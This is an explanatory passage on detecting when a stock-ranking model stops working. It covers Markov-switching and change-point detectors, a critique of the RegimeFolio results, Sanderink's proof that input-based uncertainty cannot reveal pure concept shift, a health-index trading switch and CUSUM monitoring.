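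Real failures can combine both kinds of shift. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink counted 39 sustained drops in the ranking model's accuracy between 2016 and 2025. In 23 of them, a measure of input changes was not above its normal level over the preceding 20 trading days. Another measure might divide the cases differently, but the figures suggest failures without a visible warning are common.

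### Detectors based on market data

The best-known way to detect regimes is a Markov-switching model, which the economist James Hamilton published in 1989 to describe business cycles. It assumes that the economy or market moves between a few hidden states, with a fixed probability of switching at each step.

Suppose a market has a calm state with daily volatility of 1% and a turbulent state with daily volatility of 3%. A calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a turbulent one, and a turbulent day has a 5% chance of being followed by a calm one. If the program estimated a 5% probability of turbulence yesterday, today's starting probability is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.7%. Bayes' rule then updates this figure according to how likely today's return would be in each state. A fall of 2% raises the probability of turbulence to 11%, a fall of 3% to 52%, and a fall of 4% to 96%.

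Change-point detection allows for the market entering a state it has not been in before. Adams and MacKay's 2007 Bayesian version keeps a probability for every possible number of days since the last change. When new returns fit the recent pattern badly, the method raises the probability that a new pattern has just begun. It then has very little data to estimate that pattern.

Volatility thresholds are simpler still. A program can compare the VIX with its range over the past year and treat readings in the top third as a turbulent regime.

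*RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used such thresholds to choose between forecasting models. It divided 34 large US stocks into seven sectors and trained separate models for each sector in low, medium and high volatility. Each day, it used the models for the current regime and a covariance matrix estimated from past days in the same regime. It held no short positions and put at most 15% of its capital in one stock.

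Zhang and colleagues report that their portfolio returned 137% between 2020 and 2024, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.17, and that their forecasts were 15% to 20% more accurate than those of the comparison models. But they also write that they trained the models on 2020 to 2023 and tested them on 2024. If so, four of the five years included in the reported return are training data.

The choice of thresholds raises a similar doubt. Dividing the VIX into thirds gave the Sharpe ratio of 1.17, compared with 1.06 for a division at the 25th and 75th percentiles and 0.94 for fixed levels. With five years of data, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, so the ranking could easily be luck. The thirds also contain exactly 420 days each, which would happen automatically if the thresholds were calculated from the whole period, but hardly ever if they were calculated from the previous year, as the paper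 describes. The comparison may therefore have used future VIX values.

Even a sound version of this method would mainly help when the right forecast depends on volatility. Markov-switching models, change-point detectors and VIX thresholds that use only market returns or volatility don't measure whether a particular model's forecasts still work. In the analyst example, the market as a whole could behave exactly as before.

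### A model that predicts ranking errors

In two 2026 papers, Sanderink asked whether a measure of the model's own uncertainty can do better. Both papers used the model described earlier, which ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks, with data from February 2016 to February 2025. Sanderink retrained the model every month, which gave 109 test periods. Sanderink developed the method on the years to 2023 and reserved the 14 months from January 2024 as a holdout for the final test.

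The error of a ranking is the distance between a stock's predicted and actual positions. If a stock's score is at the 90th percentile and its return over the next 20 trading days is at the 40th, the error is 0.50. Sanderink predicts this error for each stock using direct error prediction, the two-model method described earlier. The second model's inputs include the stock's score and rank, its volatility and trading volume, and the state of the market. Sanderink then subtracts a low percentile of recent errors as an estimate of unavoidable noise, and treats the remainder as the stock's uncertainty.

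In the holdout, stocks with higher measured uncertainty had larger errors on average. The average error was 0.253 for the fifth of stocks with the lowest measured uncertainty and 0.427 for the fifth with the highest. Error had a correlation of 0.192 with measured uncertainty and 0.010 with the stock's recent volatility.

But much of this pattern may come from the way ranks work. A stock ranked in the middle can be wrong by at most 50 percentile points, while a stock at the top can be wrong by 100. If the scores were random, a stock at percentile *p* would have an average error of

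(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)/2

If a model's ranking of stocks were unrelated to their actual ranking, its expected error would be 0.25 for a stock in the middle of the predicted ranking and 0.45 for one at the 95th percentile. The average error would be 0.253 for the middle fifth of stocks and 0.453 for the top and bottom tenths together, close to the range in the holdout. The rank correlation between a stock's distance from the middle and its error would be 0.25, higher than the 0.192 that the second model achieved.

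The ranking model's scores were almost random in the holdout, so this simple rule might have worked at least as well as the second model. Sanderink compares the second model with the absolute size of the score, but not with the distance from the middle rank.

Sanderink's July paper tries to remove the effect of rank and finds that 95% of the second model's correlation with errors remains. As described, the test fits a curve that only rises or only falls as rank increases. Such a curve cannot fully capture errors that are large at both ends of the ranking, so the test probably removes only part of the effect.

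### Why inverse sizing cuts the best trades

Uncertainty is a poor guide to position size because it tends to be highest for the stocks with the most extreme scores, which are the ones the portfolio trades. The portfolio buys the ten stocks with the highest scores and shorts the ten with the lowest. Across 1,865 days, the median correlation between a stock's measured uncertainty and the absolute size of its score was 0.616.

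If the strongest pick has a measured uncertainty of 0.25 and a weaker one has 0.10, a rule that divides position sizes by the square root of uncertainty would put 37% less money into the strongest pick than into the weaker one. The rule makes more sense when a model forecasts returns, because a strong forecast is then not necessarily an uncertain one.

The sorting rule of Liu and colleagues barely changed the results because the stocks with extreme scores already have the highest uncertainty. Sanderink's version adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the score when choosing stocks to buy and subtracts it when choosing stocks to short, so it selects mostly the same stocks as the score alone.

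Sanderink instead proposes a cap that reduces a position by 30% if the stock's uncertainty is among the highest 15% that day and leaves other positions unchanged.

### A limit on what scores can reveal

If the second model can predict the error for each stock, a high average predicted error might indicate that the whole strategy has failed. Sanderink proves that this average cannot detect the failure under pure concept shift.

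Suppose the ranking model is either working or broken today, and a detector receives only the predicted errors for all the stocks. Let δ be the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any event concerning those predicted errors. Then δ is 0 if their joint distribution is the same in both cases, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap.

The detector's balanced accuracy is the average of its success rate on broken days and its success rate on working days. A coin toss scores 50%. The proof takes four steps:

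1. The detector raises an alarm for certain patterns of predicted errors. Let *B* be the probability of an alarm when the model is broken and *W* the probability when it works.
2. The success rates are *B* on broken days and 1 − *W* on working days, so balanced accuracy is (1 + *B* − *W*)/2.
3. The second model is a fixed formula that turns inputs into predicted errors. Each alarm pattern therefore corresponds to a set of inputs, and *B* − *W* is the difference in that set's probability between the two regimes. By definition, this difference is at most δ.
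4. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most (1 + δ)/2.

With δ = 0.1, no detector of this kind can exceed 55%. In the example with the analysts, δ is zero and the best possible result is 50%, however many stocks the program follows. The same limit applies to ensemble disagreement, dropout and any measure of input drift, since all are calculated from the inputs. It also applies to a detector that combines many days, with δ measured over the whole sequence of inputs.

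Sanderink acknowledges that researchers who study changing data already knew that inputs alone cannot reveal pure concept shift. This limit also does not apply to outside information, such as news that a large competitor has started using the same signal.

An experiment by Sanderink shows that predicted errors can reveal when an image classifier is failing if the pictures have changed, but not if only their labels have. Sanderink predicted the classifier's errors on 95 batches of 10,000 distorted pictures and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average predicted error identified high-error batches with an AUROC of 0.955, because distortion changes the inputs. When Sanderink kept the pictures the same and shuffled their labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.5. This was certain in advance, because shuffling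 the labels leaves no trace in the pictures.

On the stock data, using the average predicted error to predict the days when the ranking would fail gave an AUROC of 0.55. The AUROC was 0.75 in the first months of 2024, when the inputs were also changing, but that figure covers only 84 days.

### A switch based on recent accuracy

The alternative is to monitor how well the model's recent rankings have worked. Sanderink averages past daily RankICs, with the weight of each day halving every 30 trading days. Each RankIC is available only after 20 trading days, the length of the forecast. The program subtracts small amounts from the average for input drift and for disagreement with another ranking model, then converts the result into a health index between 0 and 1. If the index is below 0.38, the program holds no positions.

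The table shows how well several measures distinguished days with a positive RankIC from the rest:

| Measure | AUROC, whole period | AUROC, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Low VIX relative to the past year | 0.449 | 0.504 |
| Low market volatility | 0.596 | 0.569 |
| Recent accuracy alone | 0.715 | 0.698 |
| Full health index | 0.721 | 0.750 |

Avoiding days with a high VIX was slightly worse than guessing. Using recent accuracy worked much better, and the deductions for drift and disagreement added almost nothing over the whole period.

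The AUROC of 0.721 measures how well the index predicts the sign of the RankIC that has just become known, which belongs to a ranking made 20 trading days earlier. That RankIC is already part of the average in the index, and consecutive values are very similar. A trader deciding whether to follow today's ranking needs to predict the RankIC that today's ranking will eventually have. When Sanderink tested the index for this purpose, the AUROC over the whole period was only 0.523.

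The switch kept the program out of the market on 47% of days. On the days it traded, the RankIC used in the test was positive 80% of the time, compared with 66% on all days. But about half of the days it skipped also had a positive RankIC.

Sanderink also compared the switch with a VIX rule in eight periods between 2018 and 2024. The switch was right in seven and the VIX rule in five, a difference that is not statistically significant. These results are based on averages over each period, which can hide many wrong decisions on individual days. For example, the model worked well in 2018, and the switch counted as correct that year because its average score was high enough to trade, even though it stayed out of the market on 62% of days.

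The delay is visible in 2024. In March, the average RankIC was already −0.112, but the health index was still above the threshold, at 0.495, and the program kept trading. The index fell below the threshold in April, and the program had stopped trading by May.

### What the switch cost

The strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio without the switch:

| Policy | Sharpe ratio, whole period | Sharpe ratio, holdout | Drawdown, March to July 2024 |
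|---|---|---|---|
| Always trade, equal amounts | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| Always trade, less in volatile stocks | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Switch, equal amounts | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Switch, less in volatile stocks | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Switch, less in volatile stocks, cap on uncertain ones | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

Sanderink recommends the last policy, which reduced the Sharpe ratio from 2.730 to 1.877 over the whole period and from 1.650 to 0.925 in the holdout. In return, the drawdown was 0.7 percentage points smaller, but it comes from only three monthly returns.

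Some of the lower Sharpe ratio comes from being out of the market. A program that skipped 47% of months at random would have had a Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.74, since its average return would fall by 47% and its volatility by only about 17%. The switch with equal amounts reached 1.928, but over seven and a half years of data, that difference is too small to rule out luck.

Sanderink defends the switch as a measure of whether the model is valid, rather than whether it makes money. On this view, profits earned while the RankIC is near zero are luck, and a careful trader should be willing to miss them. A trader with several strategies could move the money to another one instead of holding cash.

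A few months of profit are weak evidence that the model works, so the profits could be luck, but a low RankIC does not necessarily mean they are. RankIC measures the order of the whole list, while the portfolio holds only the ten stocks at each end. The model could therefore rank the middle of the list badly and still pick good trades.

Varying exposure gradually with the health index did worse than switching fully on or off. Its Sharpe ratio in the holdout was −0.34, because the program was still holding small positions when the strategy recovered.

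Conformal intervals did not help either. Sanderink scaled the intervals for ranking errors by each stock's measured uncertainty. This made them much better calibrated, reducing the difference in coverage between the most and least uncertain thirds of stocks from 22 percentage points to 4. But none of the eight trading rules tested with these intervals produced a measurable gain. The best raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.23.

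### How much weight the two papers can bear

All of these results come from one author and one group of stocks. Sanderink chose the list of AI-related companies knowing which ones had become important by 2022 to 2024, then applied it to the whole period from 2016. This probably inflates the strategy's returns, which were 87% a year above what standard risk factors explain.

The holdout is also very short, at 284 trading days. Each RankIC covers 20 days of returns, so neighbouring values overlap almost completely, leaving about 14 effective observations. The health index's AUROC is 0.750, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.85. According to the July paper, the holdout Sharpe ratios are based on only five complete months, although *When Alpha Breaks* labels the same figures as 14 months.

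The ranking model also failed the test that Sanderink had set in advance. Its median RankIC in the holdout was 0.017, below the required minimum of 0.04. A weak model is a reasonable subject for a study of model failure, but we can learn little from it about how the switch would work with a model that remained useful.

*When Alpha Breaks* also contains different Sharpe ratios for the same policies. Sanderink's main table and text disagree as follows:

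| Policy, all with the switch | Whole period, table | Whole period, text | Holdout, table | Holdout, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less in volatile stocks | 1.886 | 0.817 | 0.375 | 0.191 |
| Less in volatile stocks, cap on uncertain ones | 1.877 | 0.884 | 0.925 | 0.316 |
| Sizes reduced by uncertainty, after removing its link to the score | 1.987 | 0.810 | 0.953 | −0.450 |

Another table gives 1.864 and 0.906 for the policy with the cap. The cap improves the Sharpe ratio over the whole period in the text but slightly reduces it in the main table. Continuous sizing by uncertainty is the worst of these policies in the text and the best in the main table. The claim that the cap earns more than the alternatives depends on these numbers, but the geometric argument against inverse sizing does not.

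The proof is the most secure part of the work because it uses no stock data. The results on the switch support the claim that a VIX rule can miss model failure more strongly than the claim that the proposed replacement would make money.

### The choice between speed and evidence

A model can lose money while a detector waits for outcomes. A detector that monitors inputs can respond immediately, but it cannot detect pure concept shift. Sanderink combined the two by adding same-day input drift to the slower accuracy measure. At the same false-alarm rate, the median gain in warning time was zero days.

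Using earlier outcomes worked better. The program can calculate a provisional RankIC after five trading days instead of waiting for all 20. It then keeps a running total called a CUSUM:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *μ*₀ − *x*ₜ − *κ*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest provisional RankIC, *μ*₀ is its normal level, and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary noise. If *μ*₀ is 0.07 and *κ* is 0.05, a day with a RankIC of −0.10 adds 0.12 to the total, while a normal day subtracts 0.05. The program raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit, which takes a run of bad days rather than a single one.

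In the development period, the CUSUM caught 10 of the 21 failures that came without a warning in the inputs, while the slower average caught five. When both methods caught a failure, the CUSUM typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

A modest decline in accuracy can take years to confirm. For a drop of size Δ in the average RankIC, Sanderink estimates the number of trading days needed as

4*v*/Δ² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

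where *v* is the variance of the daily RankIC and φ is the correlation between one day's value and the next. The factor 4 requires the drop to be two standard errors. For this model, *v* is 0.0116 and φ is 0.847. A drop of 0.028 would take about 720 trading days to confirm, or almost three years. The much larger drop in 2024, from 0.072 to 0.010, would take about 150 trading days, or seven months. A trader can act sooner, but only by accepting more false alarms.

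Using more stocks would make each day's RankIC less noisy. Sanderink calculates that it would take about 2,070 stocks to confirm the smaller drop within 30 trading days, if nothing else changed.

Since detection will often be late, a trader can allow for the delay when choosing position sizes. Suppose a model works for five years on average and the program takes seven months to detect its failure. The program spends about a tenth of its trading time following a model that no longer works. If the expected return is zero after the failure, the average expected return is about a tenth lower than the working model's. If the signal reverses, as in the example with the analysts, the average is about a fifth lower.
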